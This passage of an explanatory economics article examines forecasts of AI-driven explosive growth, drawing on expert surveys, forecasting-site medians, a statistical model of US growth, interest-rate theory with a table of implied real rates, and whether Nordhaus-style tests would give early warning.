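AI research may lose less between these stages, because researchers often use what they develop and can test a new method within days. The same caution still applies to counts of code or completed tasks at AI companies, since doubling the number of experiments produces much less than double the progress if most of the extra ones test minor ideas.

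### What do forecasters expect?

Expectations about AI have shifted faster than expectations about growth. In a large 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at all cognitive and physical tasks by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In a smaller 2024 survey, 63% of AI researchers expected artificial general intelligence within 20 years. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062. By April 2026, the median had moved to 2032. All these figures appear in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026).

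None of those questions was about economic growth, and an early date for general AI does not imply an early date for explosive growth. O'Neill and colleagues think forecasts of output differ so widely mainly because AI researchers expect general AI and most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues asked the experts directly and found more disagreement about AI's economic effects than about its progress. This suggests that even if AI improves, the two groups will keep disagreeing until its effects on output are visible.

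Some people in the industry have made forecasts that will soon be testable. FAI quotes Elon Musk, who expected double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months and thought triple-digit growth possible within about five years. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon guessed, more modestly, that American growth would exceed 5% in 2027.

FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 to see which outcomes would be surprising. Even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall far outside the model's 99% range. Growth of 5% would not, so Roon could be right even if nothing fundamental has changed. The model uses only five years of data, but the conclusion is sensible because the United States has had many quarters of growth above 5%.

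FAI also checked Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI takes this to mean that growth should have reached at least that rate from 2002. Up to 2024, it did so only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the passage out of later versions of his essay.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so interest rates may be a better guide to expectations than surveys. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders must then offer savers a higher return. Companies that expect very profitable machines will also pay more to borrow. Economists often write the first effect as

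r = ρ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ (rho) measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ (theta) is how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who is getting richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%.

Explosive growth would push interest rates far higher. Suppose investors see some chance that growth will stay at 2% for five years and then jump to 30% for the next five, and otherwise expect it to remain at 2% throughout. The table shows the ten-year interest rate for different values of that chance.

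| Chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A small chance of much faster growth raises interest rates only modestly. A bond's payment would be worth little to people if that growth made them rich, so they mostly consider the ordinary future in which they would need the money. A 20% chance adds only 1.6 percentage points, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily raise or lower rates by that much.

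The Stanford tracker uses the yields on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In July 2026 it described them as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution" and graded them as mild evidence. An earlier version had graded them neutral, but the change may reflect only a small move across the threshold between the two grades.

Real yields have never been close to 7.7% since the United States started selling inflation-protected bonds in 1997, so investors as a group are not behaving as if explosive growth within ten years were more likely than not. They could well believe the chance is 10 or 20%, but we can't tell from interest rates, because ordinary causes could have the same effect as that belief. Rates would also rise if people expected a catastrophe, since someone who doesn't expect to be alive in ten years has little reason to save.

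Investors may also be wrong. Bond investors have no special knowledge of AI, and those who expect explosive growth may prefer to buy shares in chip companies, in which case their views would have little effect on bond prices.

### Would the tests give early warning?

Nordhaus hoped that signs of acceleration would appear before a singularity. In his model they would, because computers replace labour gradually over several decades and capital's share of income rises throughout. A society that tracked these changes would have plenty of time to prepare.

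There is less warning if growth is hyperbolic. In the example where growth starts at 3.1% and the singularity comes after 32 years, growth reaches 5% in year 12, which would count as normal in FAI's model. It reaches 10% in year 22, which is clearly too fast for an ordinary boom, but it passes 20% only five years later.

The warning could be even shorter if the acceleration began inside AI companies. The leading developers employ around 10,000 people, so few that even a tenfold increase in their productivity would not be noticeable in national statistics. Output would rise noticeably only after other businesses had bought the resulting systems and reorganized around them. The official productivity figures then take another five weeks to appear, and longer to become reliable.

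Nordhaus's tests would mostly confirm that kind of acceleration after it had begun. The Stanford lab accepts this, since it deliberately chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators. Task lengths, research speed and algorithmic efficiency should all change earlier, but they are also more likely to give false alarms, because research can speed up a great deal without economic growth speeding up.
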